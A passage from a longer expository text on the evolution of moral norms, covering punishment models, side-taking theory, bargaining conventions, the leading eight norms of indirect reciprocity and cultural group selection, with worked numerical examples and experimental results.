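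A norm can be an equilibrium without being evolutionarily stable. Harms and Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution of Moral Norms*, give the example of tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. In a population where everyone plays tit-for-tat, a person who always cooperates does equally well. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become common by drift, and defectors could then exploit them.

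Threats to stop helping also work badly in large groups, as the philosopher Chandra Sripada argues in *Punishment and the strategic structure of moral systems* (2005). If ten people cooperate and one defects, the other nine can respond only by defecting too, which hurts all of them. If they overlook one or two defectors, the defectors prosper and multiply, but if they overlook none, a single mistake ends cooperation. If each person slips up one time in a hundred, a group of ten gets through a round without a mistake 90% of the time, but a group of a hundred only 37% of the time.

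### Punishment can uphold almost any rule

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, studied a different threat. Their model, as Sripada describes it, has a large group whose members meet repeatedly. In each round, everyone first cooperates or defects, and then each person can punish any of the others for what they did. Punishing someone harms the punisher by k and the target by h. The rest of the group can therefore hurt a defector without hurting one another. Boyd and Richerson found that the strategy of cooperating, punishing those who defect, and punishing those who fail to punish is evolutionarily stable however large the group is.

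Their title includes "or anything else" because the first phase need not involve cooperation. The rule could be to wear a certain hat. If the punishment is severe enough, individuals do better by complying, whatever the rule requires.

Suppose each person in a village loses 1 unit of benefit per season by obeying a norm. A violator loses 5 if everybody else punishes her, and 5q if only a share q of them do. Villagers are therefore better off obeying when 5q is more than 1, which means when more than a fifth of the others punish. If 30% punish, a violator loses 1.5 to save 1, but if only 10% punish, she loses 0.5 and the norm begins to collapse.

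The calculation uses how much a person loses by obeying the norm, but not the norm's purpose. Suppose one village has a norm of helping to clear the irrigation channel, and each villager's work brings benefits worth 3 in total, spread evenly over the village. A second village has a norm of burning a basket of grain for the dead, which benefits no one, and a third village has neither norm.

| Village | Each villager's payoff if all obey | Payoff to a lone violator |
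|---|---|---|
| Clears the channel | 2 | about −2 |
| Burns grain | −1 | −5 |
| Has neither norm | 0 | (no rule to break) |

Both norms are stable, because in each village a lone violator does worse than her neighbours. But they are not equally fit when we compare villages, because the people who clear the channel end up with 3 more each than the people who burn grain. Competition between villages may eventually favour clearing the channel, and Richerson and Henrich (2012) think that such competition has spread group-beneficial institutions over human history. Within the grain-burning village, though, an individual still does better by burning grain.

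Punishment cannot stabilize literally "anything else." If the norm cost 4 to obey, more than four-fifths of the village would have to punish violators, and if it cost 6, the norm would fail even if everyone punished. A less costly norm can survive with just over a fifth of the village punishing, but the model does not explain how a new norm reaches that share.

### Who pays for punishing

Punishing takes effort and risks retaliation, so a villager would do better to obey the norm herself and leave the punishing to others. Suppose each villager breaks the norm by mistake one season in a hundred, so that the village sees about one violation a season. If each person who helps to punish a violation loses 0.1, a villager who never punishes is 0.1 better off per season than one who does. If people copy their more successful neighbours, punishing becomes rarer until fewer than a fifth of them do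 it, and then obeying the norm stops being worthwhile too. Henrich and Boyd (2001) report Boyd and Richerson's finding that punishing cannot exceed a modest frequency even where punishers personally gain more from it than they lose.

For this reason the strategy in Boyd and Richerson's model includes punishing those who fail to punish. A villager who stays at home while the others deal with a violator saves 0.1 but now risks losing up to 5. With the same penalties as before, taking part leaves her better off once more than 2% of the village would punish her absence.

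But someone also has to punish the people who stay at home, and someone has to punish those who fail to punish them. Henrich and Boyd object that adding more levels of punishment only moves the problem to the next level. Sripada thinks one rule could cover every level: if an act is morally required, so is punishing people who fail to do it. He finds the idea in Immanuel Kant, who imagined the people of an island agreeing to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. Kant held that they must first execute the last murderer in prison or share the guilt of the murder.

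Sripada admits that it isn't clear whether such a rule is stable at every level, since real people would apply it reliably at only one or two. He gives two reasons for optimism. First, punishing often takes little effort compared with the harm it does. Gossip can ruin a man's livelihood, and a single match can burn down his house. Second, people seldom get the chance to save effort by not punishing at the higher levels, because somebody must first break the rule and somebody else must then fail to punish it. If each kind of lapse happens one time in a hundred, a chance to neglect the second level comes up about once in 10,000 occasions, and a chance to neglect the third about once in a million.

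This rarity creates a problem for Sripada's argument. People who almost never get a chance to profit from neglecting the higher levels will also almost never suffer for it. Willingness to punish at those levels would then be nearly neutral in a village of a hundred, and drift could remove it.

Some other force might sustain punishment. Henrich and Boyd's own proposal, as Sripada describes it, relies on people's tendency to copy whatever is common. Even a weak tendency could outweigh a very small difference in payoff. Another proposal is that people who punish show they would make good partners. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) proposes competition between groups. Scientific American describes a later model by Boyd, Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which people punish cheaters together, so each punisher gives up less as more join in.

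Whether people punish non-punishers is less certain. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls it a questionable assumption about humans. Sripada conceded in 2005 that nobody had studied it directly, and relied instead on evidence that people regard punishment as a duty. That evidence offers some support, but a person can think murderers ought to suffer without wanting to harm a neighbour who did not help catch one.

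### Sripada on moral diversity

Many evolutionary theorists have tried to explain morality by reciprocity, the exchange of help for help. Besides the difficulty of explaining cooperation in large groups this way, Sripada objects that reciprocity can support only some kinds of rule. A hunter can withhold meat from someone who never shares, but a man cannot deter his neighbour from beating a child by beating his own child. Copying the offence also does nothing to discourage incest, cruelty to animals or the breaking of food taboos.

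His third objection is that people don't respond to rule-breaking the way a theory based on reciprocity predicts. If each family may draw a fixed amount of water from a shared well and one takes too much, the theory predicts that the others will take too much as well. According to Sripada, they usually condemn the offender, refuse him water, drive him out or hit him. He counts even a raised eyebrow at a public gathering as punishment if it conveys blame.

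Sripada uses this flexibility to explain why moral norms differ so much between societies. He cites differences in rules about violence, rank, marriage and exchange. He adds that some norms, such as burdensome food taboos and rules that treat women and men unequally, seem to make people worse off. In his view, theories of reciprocity predict uniform rules that benefit everyone. If punishment can support almost any rule, different groups could settle on different rules, including bad ones.

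His contrast is too sharp in one respect. Dora and Edith use only reciprocity, and they can still end up with an unequal or wasteful arrangement. Under the folk theorem, variety can arise without a separate phase of punishment. Punishment widens the range of subjects that norms can cover, since it can enforce rules about diet or dress that have nothing to do with exchanging favours.

The diversity of norms is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two societies may have different norms simply because they live under different conditions, like Darwin's bees and Victorians. Boyd and Richerson's result shows that identical villages could settle on different norms, but a survey of human customs can't show how often this happened unless it also compares the societies' conditions.

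Experiments raise doubts about how freely people punish. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) compared theories that punishment evolved to maintain cooperative group norms with theories that it evolved to increase personal gains from cooperation. In every test where their predictions differed, participants behaved as the second set predicted. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* states its result in its title, which suggests that being unusual is not enough to provoke punishment. If people punish mainly to get better treatment from their partners, the norm of burning grain is harder to maintain than the norm of clearing the channel. That would considerably narrow what "anything else" can include. It would not rule out the food taboos, which some societies do enforce, but they would need further explanation.

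Different norms do not always mean different values. People who drive on the left and people who drive on the right all want to arrive safely. If the grain burners obeyed only from fear, they could have the same value system as the channel clearers, since both would rather give up 1 than lose 5. Their values conflict if they judge acts by their norms. In that case, the grain burners think a household that keeps its grain deserves to suffer, and the channel clearers think the same of a household that wastes it.

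We cannot tell from the model which of these is the case, because people who follow the norm out of fear and people who sincerely believe in it act the same way for as long as the norm lasts. Avataneo, Norman and Persico study preferences directly in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*. They treat concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity as five ways of modifying the payoffs in a simple two-player game, and find that the five are distinct and evolutionarily stable. This makes it more plausible that selection can sustain differences in what people want, as well as in what they do.

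### Taking sides in other people's quarrels

DeScioli and Kurzban (2013), in *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality*, propose that moral condemnation helps bystanders choose the same side in a dispute. Suppose a hungry man takes grain from a full store, and he and the owner both ask the same twenty neighbours for support. Each neighbour will offend somebody, and her main concern is how many of the others end up against her.

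*The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment* (DeScioli, 2016) compares three ways for neighbours to choose sides in a dispute. If they always support the person of higher status, they will agree with each other, but that person learns he can exploit everyone else. If each supports her own friends, the sides are often evenly matched and the fight grows. In some small societies, squabbles between two people have drawn in hundreds. The third way is to oppose whoever did the more wrongful act. Neighbours who share moral rules will then agree, and the person they support will change from one dispute to the next.

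Suppose there are twenty neighbours, and each loses 1 point for every neighbour on the other side. If they split ten against ten, everyone loses 10. If nineteen support the owner and one supports the hungry man, the nineteen lose 1 each and the one loses 19. So each neighbour does best by joining the majority, and it makes no difference to her which side that is. A rule against stealing puts them all on the owner's side, and a rule against refusing to share puts them all on the hungry man's. DeScioli uses this pair of rules to argue that opposite rules can coordinate bystanders equally well.

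The theory also partly explains why people punish wrongdoers instead of leaving it to others. A neighbour who has to take a side in a quarrel does better by joining nineteen others against the wrongdoer than by siding with the wrongdoer. If she can stay out of the quarrel, she is again tempted to leave the punishing to others.

DeScioli's evidence is strongest against the idea that moral rules are rough guides to helping others. In one experiment, participants were more willing to kill a brother to save five brothers than to kill a stranger to save five strangers. If reluctance to kill came from a simple habit of altruism, they should have been more reluctant to kill the brother. He also points out that people condemn acts that they themselves say do little or no harm. These findings fit his theory that moral judgement evolved for taking sides, but they don't prove it, since other theories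 could also explain rules that focus on acts.

The theory constrains moral rules in two ways. First, a rule has to refer to what people did. "Support the taller man" would coordinate the neighbours perfectly, but it would let tall men take what they liked. Second, the rules have to cover the disputes people actually have. *Morality*, an essay from the Center for Humans and Nature, lists violence, sex and resources among them. The second requirement limits the rules' topics more than their content, because a rule about grain could still favour either side.

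The bystanders are indifferent between the two rules only while they have no stake in the dispute. DeScioli cites experiments in which people argue for whichever moral rules benefit them most. A neighbour with a full store will prefer the rule against stealing, and one who often goes hungry will prefer the rule against refusing to share. If most people in the village often go hungry, the rule against refusing to share may have more supporters when the village first debates the rules. But once the village has settled on either rule, a neighbour who follows the other still ends up alone against nineteen. Self-interest therefore affects which rule a group adopts more than whether the rule lasts.

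A rule can also coordinate bystanders well while doing great damage to the group. If everyone sided with killers against their victims' families, bystanders would avoid fighting one another, but the group would lose many members. DeScioli accepts that the theory allows for destructive rules. The theory supports the claim that opposite rules can both be stable, but it doesn't establish whether groups that adopt them do equally well.

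### Dividing a harvest

Different norms for dividing goods can produce the same total payoff. Harms and Skyrms use a game called Divide-the-Dollar, shown here with 100 sacks of grain. Two people each demand a number of sacks without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 form an equilibrium. If one person asks for 70 and the other for 30, the second would get nothing by asking for 31 and would lose a sack by asking for 29.

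A convention of 70 and 30 needs a way to decide who gets the 70. Without one, a population can end up with a mixture in which four-sevenths of people always demand 70 and the rest always demand 30. Both groups then average 30 sacks, because people who demand 70 get nothing when they meet each other. A newcomer who demanded 50 would average only about 21, so demanding 50 would not spread, even though everyone would get 50 if they all demanded it.

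If people have visible roles, such as landowner and tenant, nobody has to waste anything. One convention gives each of them 50 sacks, and the other gives the landowner 70 and the tenant 30. Both distribute all 100 sacks, and neither party can gain by breaking the convention alone. People who judge acts by these conventions have incompatible value systems, since one group approves of a tenant who holds out for 50 and the other condemns her. These groups would still disagree about the rule if they changed places, unlike the two groups who fought over the river.

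Which convention emerges depends on where the population starts. Suppose landowners demand either 50 or 70, and tenants demand either 50 or 30.

| | Tenant demands 50 | Tenant demands 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner demands 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 30 |
| Landowner demands 70 | 0 and 0 | 70 and 30 |

A landowner does better by demanding 70 if more than five-sevenths of tenants demand 30, and a tenant does better by demanding 30 if more than two-fifths of landowners demand 70. Let x be the share of landowners who demand 70 and y the share of tenants who demand 30. In the standard model of selection, called the replicator dynamics, a demand spreads in proportion to its advantage. So x grows at rate x(1 − x)(70y − 50) and y at rate y(1 − y)(50x − 20).

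Neither convention needs an unusual starting point. If all pairs of starting values for x and y count equally, about 60% lead to the equal split and about 40% to the 70/30 convention. Starting from x = 0.3 and y = 0.6, for example, both shares fall to zero and everyone demands 50. Starting from x = 0.5 and y = 0.8, both rise until all landowners get 70. The exact percentages depend on which demands people consider, and real starting points aren't evenly distributed.

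Harms and Skyrms report that when small random shocks, such as rare mistakes, keep disturbing a population, in the long run it spends most of its time at the equal split. The table shows that the equal split is harder to upset. Once everyone follows the 70/30 convention, landowners would do better to demand 50 if more than about 28.6% of tenants held out for 50 at the same time. Upsetting the equal split would take more than 40% of landowners demanding 70 at once.

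How long a convention lasts depends on the size of the group. Suppose there are ten landowners and ten tenants, and each makes the wrong demand one time in a hundred. Enough tenants err at once to upset the 70/30 convention about once in 9,000 rounds, while enough landowners err at once to upset the equal split only about once in 41 million rounds. With a hundred tenants, even the first kind of accident is so unlikely that it would never happen in a real village, so either convention could outlast any society that had it.

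An equal total number of sacks also does not guarantee equal fitness. If the number of children a household raises is proportional to the square root of its grain, a landowner and tenant with 50 sacks each together raise about 2% more children than a pair with 70 and 30, which is a big difference in a large population. Groups following the two conventions are equally fit only if an extra sack helps a rich household about as much as a poor one.

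### When the worse norm is easier to reach

A norm can be less fit than its rival and still take over from more starting points. Harms and Skyrms illustrate this with the stag hunt. Two hunters who both go after a stag get 4 each, but one who goes after a stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who goes after hares gets 3 whatever the other does. If a share p of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter averages 4p, which is more than 3 only when p is above three-quarters. So three-quarters of the possible starting values of p lead to a population of hare hunters, who earn 3, and the rest lead to stag hunters, who earn 4. In the long run, random shocks also favour hunting hares.

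Both norms are evolutionarily stable within a population, because a rare stag hunter among hare hunters gets almost nothing and a rare hare hunter among stag hunters gets 3 while the others get about 4. But a population of stag hunters is a third better off than a population of hare hunters, so the two norms are not equally fit when populations are compared.

A few dissenters who recognise each other can sometimes escape the worse norm by using the secret handshake, hunting stag together and hares with everyone else. Punishment makes escape harder. Two households in the grain-burning village who agreed to keep their grain would have to hide it from everyone else to avoid punishment, whereas hare hunters have no reason to object if two of their neighbours hunt stag.

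## A worked case: eight rules for judging others

A village can also enforce a norm without attacking anyone, by refusing to help people who have behaved badly. Theorists call this mechanism indirect reciprocity. A woman helps one neighbour, and another neighbour, who has heard about it, later helps her. This requires a social norm that determines which acts earn good standing. Researchers have examined every simple norm of this kind, so we can calculate how close the successful ones are in fitness.

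*The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019) takes a historical example from Avner Greif. In the eleventh century, a group of Mediterranean traders used one another as agents overseas. They agreed that no member would ever employ an agent who had cheated one of them, and that anyone who cheated such an agent had done nothing wrong.

The exemption matters because, without it, refusing to help a cheat would damage a person's own standing. This happens under image scoring, a norm in which a person's standing depends only on whether she helped the last time she had the chance. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) explains that people might then go on helping cheats to protect their own reputations.

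### Five shared judgements and three open ones

Most models use a donation game. In each round, every person can help someone she meets at random, and someone else can help her. Helping lowers her payoff by c and raises the other person's by a larger amount, b. Everyone is in either good or bad standing. After each decision, the community updates the standing of the person who made it, based on her old standing, the other person's standing and whether she helped. A norm must therefore cover eight kinds of act. Each can earn good or bad standing, which makes 256 ways of judging. There are also 16 ways of acting on people's standing, so there are 4,096 strategies in total.

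The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched these strategies and found eight, called the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable despite errors. According to *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations* (2021), no others do so over a broad range of benefits and costs. All eight share the following judgements.

| Person deciding | Person in need | Standing after helping | Standing after refusing |
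|---|---|---|---|
| Good standing | Good standing | good | bad |
| Bad standing | Good standing | good | bad |
| Good standing | Bad standing | open | good |
| Bad standing | Bad standing | open | open |

Five judgements are fixed and the other three can each go either way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Under all of them, a person in bad standing can regain good standing by helping someone in good standing, and a person in good standing can refuse to help someone in bad standing without blame, much as the traders could cheat someone who had cheated.

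These eight rules were identified for encounters between two people. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) extends the theory to encounters among several people at once, where it had been unclear which norms other than image scoring could promote cooperation.

### How close the tie is

Suppose a helper loses c = 1, the person helped gains b = 3, everyone sees everything, and the whole village follows one of the eight rules. Nearly everyone is in good standing, so a typical person gives up 1 and receives 3 each round, a net gain of 2. If she refuses to help someone in good standing, she keeps 1 but falls into bad standing and misses the 3 she would have received next round, which leaves her 2 worse off. Someone who always refuses gains about nothing per round. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that agents who learn from experience can sustain all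 eight rules if they give each round more than c/b times the weight of the one before, here more than a third.

Mistakes create small differences between the rules. If 1% of intended acts of help fail and nothing else goes wrong, about 1% of people are in bad standing at any time, so two of them meet in only about one encounter in 10,000. The table uses the usual labels, L1 to L8. A rule is lenient if a person in good standing can help someone in bad standing without losing that good standing, and strict if she cannot.

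| Lenient rule | Strict rule | Bad person helps bad person | Bad person refuses bad person | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L2 (Consistent Standing) | good | bad | 1.9606 |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | L5 | good | good | 1.9604 |
| L4 | L6 (Stern Judging) | bad | good | 1.9604 |
| L7 (Staying) | L8 (Judging) | bad | bad | 1.9602 |

The two rules in each row have exactly equal payoffs because they differ only in how they judge a good person who helps a bad one, and under all eight rules good people refuse to do that. The largest gap between rows is 0.02% of the payoff. If groups with different rules competed and payoff determined fitness, chance would usually outweigh a gap that small unless there were thousands of groups. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) notes that all eight reach full cooperation as errors become rare.

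The rules still conflict. Suppose Hugo refused to help a neighbour in good standing, and now his own roof leaks. Greta, who is in good standing, mends it for him. In a lenient village she remains in good standing, but in a strict village she has done wrong, and the next person she asks for help should refuse. If the villagers sincerely judge her by their rule, those in the lenient village prefer that she gets help and those in the strict village prefer that she gets none, and they would still disagree if they changed places.

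This tie combines the two kinds described earlier. Each rule is stable once common, like driving on the left. The lenient and strict villages also behave alike nearly all the time, like Ada and Bruno before the pill arrived. Neither village helps Hugo, because a good person who helps him loses 1 and gains no standing. The villages disagree about an act that almost nobody commits as long as everyone has the same information.

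Strictness does affect newcomers who help everybody. With 1% of people in bad standing, such a newcomer loses an extra 0.01 per round by helping them, and in a lenient village she loses nothing more. In a strict village, each time she helps one of them she also loses her good standing and the benefit of 3 she would have received in the next round, so she is worse off by about 0.04 per round. In a village of 50, drift can overcome a disadvantage of 0.01. If people who help everyone become common, people who help nobody can exploit them.

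### When people disagree about who is good

Real villagers miss things and misunderstand what they see. Suppose Ivan heard about Hugo's refusal but Greta didn't, so she thinks Hugo is in good standing and helps him. If Ivan is lenient, he still thinks well of her. If he is strict, he thinks badly of her and refuses to help her, and people who think well of Greta then think badly of him. Private information exposes the disputed act to selection because people now commit it in good faith.

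Hilbe and colleagues simulated this in villages of 50 people, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each bystander saw a given act with probability 0.9 and misread it 5% of the time. People tended to copy others who earned more, and occasionally tried a strategy at random. Each of the eight rules competed separately against always helping and always refusing.

| Rule | Kind | Share of time the rule prevailed | Share of time "always refuse" prevailed |
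|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | lenient | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| L2 | strict | 89.1% | 10.6% |
| L3 | lenient | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| L4 | lenient | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| L5 | strict | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| L6 | strict | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| L7 | lenient | 24.4% | 70.1% |
| L8 | strict | 50.0% | 50.0% |

So the rules are far from equally fit when information is private, though a rule's leniency does not predict how well it does. L3 to L6 fail because they give a bad person a good reputation for refusing to help another bad person. People who never help can therefore gain good reputations by refusing one another. In populations split equally between followers of one of these rules, people who always help and people who never help, the rule's followers thought well of between 31% and 50% of those who never help. L8 only appears to do better, because its followers come to think badly of everyone and help no one.

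L1 and L7 each rise and fall in a cycle. People who help everyone replace the rule's followers, people who help no one exploit those helpers, and the rule's followers then return. L2 resists both kinds of rival, but disagreements also reduce cooperation among its followers. Even when people see every act, cooperation falls below 70% once they misread more than 5% of acts.

The failure of L3 (Simple Standing) is surprising because the rule can be stable once it is common. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) reports that earlier work proved Simple Standing can be evolutionarily stable under private assessment, while Stern Judging is not. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, explain that L3 fails because it has almost no chance of taking over a population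 of refusers. A rule that would last if everyone followed it may therefore never become common.

Three strategies are only a small sample, so Murase and Hilbe used a supercomputer to simulate competition among all 2,080 distinct strategies. The number is about half of 4,096 because swapping the labels "good" and "bad" changes nothing. In a single mixed population of 50, cooperation averaged less than 20%. L2 lost its advantage because lenient rules readily invaded it. When there were many such groups and people occasionally copied members of other groups, nearly full cooperation evolved under a wide range of conditions. L1 and a close variant usually spread first, and other lenient rules, such as L3 and L7, sometimes became more common later.

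The lenient rules displaced one another very slowly because they had almost the same fitness. In this model, selection determines whether people may help someone in bad standing, but it barely favors one rule over another when they differ only on how two people in bad standing should treat each other. Disagreement about the second question could therefore last much longer.

### Norms that compete for members

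Gossip can bring people's opinions back into agreement. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) models a population divided into two gossip groups. Members of a group share the same opinion of each person in the population, but the two groups may disagree and may use different norms. Each person helps those whom their group considers good. People then compare payoffs with randomly chosen others and tend to join the group that earns more.

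The model compares four norms that ignore the helper's own past standing. All four require people to help those in good standing, but they differ on how to judge acts towards people in bad standing.

| Norm | Standing after helping a bad person | Standing after refusing a bad person |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad |
| Shunning | bad | bad |
| Simple Standing (L3) | good | good |
| Stern Judging (L6) | bad | good |

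Write g₁₂ for the share of group 1 whom group 2 thinks good, and so on for the other combinations. When the groups are equally large, group 1 grows if

(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0.

The first term compares how much the members of each group gain from one another. The second compares how much help each group gets from the other.

If group 1 uses Stern Judging and group 2 uses Simple Standing, with execution and assessment errors of 2% each, both groups think well of about 96% of their own members, so the first term is close to zero. But group 2 thinks well of 83% of the Stern Judges, who think well of only 75% of group 2. With b = 3 and c = 1, the second term is 4 × 0.08 = 0.32, which makes the Stern Judges better off by about 0.16 per person per round. They gain because they refuse to help group 2 more often than group 2 refuses to help them. If the groups never interacted,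 the two norms would be equally productive.

Stern Judging can therefore start as a minority and still take over, but it dies out if that minority is below a critical size. Kessinger and colleagues found that this critical size was below half against each of the other three norms, except against Shunning when b was low. It was also below half against the rest of the leading eight, except against L8 when b was low. Stern Judging had an even greater advantage when people dealt mostly with their own group. But if two groups use the same norm, the larger one generally wins, because its members share their opinions with more of the people they meet.

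When Kessinger and colleagues replaced group gossip with private judgement, Stern Judging did badly and Simple Standing won over a range of benefits. The winner therefore depends on how reputations spread. Sidgwick could welcome this result, since it suggests that villages with and without efficient gossip have different norms because their circumstances differ. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026), which uses a similar formula to compare competing norms, lets the cost of helping vary with the environment, so the stronger norm could also depend on the environment.

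But in these models the outcome depends on the starting mix of rules as well as on circumstances. If a gossiping population starts with very few Stern Judges, Simple Standing wins, and if it starts with enough of them, Stern Judging wins. Two populations with the same costs, benefits and error rates could therefore end up condemning different people.

There is little evidence about which norm people use. Murase and Hilbe point out that Greta's case would distinguish L1 from Stern Judging. They cite one experiment in which participants usually thought well of people who helped bad group members, and note that similar experiments with infants seem to conflict with it.

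### Several rules in one population

Most of the models so far end with one rule in control, but different rules can also do equally well within a single population. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) identifies an extreme case, in which the norms give any newcomer the same payoff whatever strategy she follows.

Gaudeul and colleagues found a more ordinary kind of coexistence when they dropped the assumption that everyone shares one idea of good standing. In their model, each person knows whether her partner helped last time, and whether the person her partner met then had helped the time before. That gives four possible histories and 2⁴ = 16 strategies, from always helping to never helping. The only stable outcomes are universal refusal and two cooperative equilibria, each containing more than one strategy.

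When helping requires very little sacrifice, some people help everyone and others refuse help only to those who refused a helper. If unconditional helpers become too common, they earn less than the others, and selection restores the balance. When helping requires more sacrifice, two other groups join the mixture, one refusing only those who refused a refuser and the other refusing anyone who refused. Everyone in the mixture earns the same, although some would blame a neighbour for an act that others would excuse.

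With b = 3, c = 1 and very rare errors, the formulas of Gaudeul and colleagues imply that two-ninths of people help someone who refused a helper, and seven-ninths help someone who refused a refuser. Many mixtures of the four strategies give those totals. For example, unconditional helpers could make up almost none of the population or nearly two-ninths of it. Drift can change the mixture while selection keeps the totals steady.

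Gaudeul and colleagues tested the theory in Göttingen in March 2017 with 168 participants in groups of 12. Over 11 periods, participants chose whether to give to a partner whom they never met again. Giving earned the partner 25 tokens and cost the giver 5 in half the groups and 10 in the others. In periods 5 and 11, participants chose an action for each of the four histories, which revealed their whole strategy.

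The theory predicted the same four strategies at both costs. In period 5, 85% of participants in the low-cost groups and 76% in the high-cost groups used one of them, and in period 11 the figures were 81% and 73%. If participants had picked at random among the 16 strategies, 25% would have used one of these four.

The proportions fit much less well. Gaudeul and colleagues estimated that participants made mistakes 7.5% of the time. At that error rate, their formulas give narrow ranges for the low-cost groups.

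| Strategy | Share implied by the theory, low cost | Share of participants, low cost, period 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 3–9% | 27% |
| Refuse only those who refused a helper | 85–91% | 13% |
| Refuse only those who refused a refuser | 0–6% | 15% |
| Refuse anyone who refused | 0–6% | 25% |
| Never help | 0% | 7% |
| Other strategies | 0% | 12% |

The strategy that should have dominated was among the less common. As a group, participants hardly distinguished justified refusals from unjustified ones: 42% would help someone who had refused a refuser, and 43% would help someone who had refused a helper. The experiment supports the claim that different rules coexist, but it gives little reason to think they coexist because their payoffs are equal. Participants had only 11 periods, and they may have brought different habits into the laboratory.

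Participants who never helped are also hard to explain. Seven of the 84 people in the low-cost groups and 12 of the 84 in the high-cost groups chose this strategy in period 5, and most of them chose it again in period 11. Mistakes alone cannot account for so many. These participants tended to feel less similar to the others. Those who helped everyone except people who had refused a helper tended to score higher on a test of cognitive reflection. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that someone may help because she approves of what her partner did or because she expects others to reward her for helping, and the choices in the experiment do not distinguish between these motives.

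## What narrows the range of surviving values

Two villages that face the same costs and benefits can settle on different rules, such as Stern Judging and Simple Standing, that condemn different people. The difference may not last, because a stronger neighbour may absorb one of the villages, a series of mistakes may destabilise its rule, or the villagers may meet and agree to change it.

### Competition between groups

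Darwin thought that a high standard of morality gives a man little or no advantage over others in his tribe, but that a tribe with many brave, loyal and sympathetic members would defeat most other tribes. The usual objection is that selfish people do better than self-sacrificing ones inside every tribe, and that people who move or marry between tribes soon make the tribes alike. Boyd and Richerson avoided this objection in *Group Selection among Alternative Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (1990) by considering behaviours that are each stable once common. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, calls competition between groups with different stable behaviours equilibrium selection.

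In a stag hunt where each hunter gets 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hares and 0 for hunting stag alone, selection within a group favors whichever norm is already common. If stag-hunting groups also send out more settlers or are less likely to break up, stag hunting can spread from group to group without anyone making a sacrifice. This can happen even when groups are large, because the process does not need drift to keep them different.

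Suppose a group of 100 stag hunters takes in 20 refugees who grew up hunting hares. Hunting stag is the better choice when more than 75% of the group does it. Stag hunters now make up 83%, so the refugees do better by switching to stag. If 40 refugees arrive at once, the share falls to 71% and the hosts take up hare hunting. The origin of settlers matters for the same reason. If one stag-hunting group settles an empty valley, its members will keep hunting stag. If a few people arrive from every group in the region, a norm that is rare in the region will also be rare in the valley and will die out there.

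Migration can still erase the differences between groups if people are slow to adopt local ways. In *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) simulated 500 groups of 100 people, half starting with one norm and half with another. Each norm gave its followers a higher payoff where it was common, and neither was better for the group. People chose someone to imitate from outside their group 2% of the time. When they responded weakly to differences in payoff, the groups blended, and about a fifth of the remaining variation lay between groups, compared with about four-fifths when they responded strongly.

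The biologists Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman, with others, published models in which cultural transmission makes cooperation harder to evolve. Boyd and colleagues trace the dispute to different assumptions. In Lehmann's models, imitation is weak compared with movement between groups, or everyone mixes in each generation, so groups cannot stay at different equilibria. Boyd and colleagues reply that new practices often take over a society in less than a generation. If they are right, fast imitation maintains differences between groups, which competition between groups can then act on. It also allows two norms to persist in different groups when both serve groups equally well.

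Boyd and Richerson show in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* that a beneficial norm can spread quickly, even if no group dies out, when people also imitate successful neighbours in other groups. Such imitation lets one society combine good norms that arose in different places.

### Clan wars in New Guinea

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used ethnographers' records of New Guinea to estimate how fast competition would work if it depended on groups breaking up. Peter Turchin, a historian of social evolution, summarises their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 18% of clans went extinct in a generation of 25 years. Across the peoples in the study, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%.

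Soltis and his co-authors concluded that a single beneficial trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that each generation a fraction e of clans with the trait and a fraction f of clans without it break up, and that surviving clans of both kinds fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the trait to clans without it then grows by a factor of (1 − e)/(1 − f) per generation.

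| Clans without the trait that break up per generation | Clans with the trait that break up per generation | Years for the trait to go from 10% to 90% of clans |
|---|---|---|
| 31.3% | none | 290 |
| 16.7% | none | 600 |
| 16.7% | 13.4% | 2,800 |
| 1.6% | none | 6,800 |

Three of these rows assume that the trait protects a clan completely, which no real custom does. A custom that prevents one extinction in five would need nearly three thousand years at the median rate. Chance may outweigh weaker effects. In a region of fifty clans, a custom that lowered the extinction rate from 16.7% to 16.2% would have an advantage of about 0.006, well below 1/50, so chance would largely determine whether it spread.

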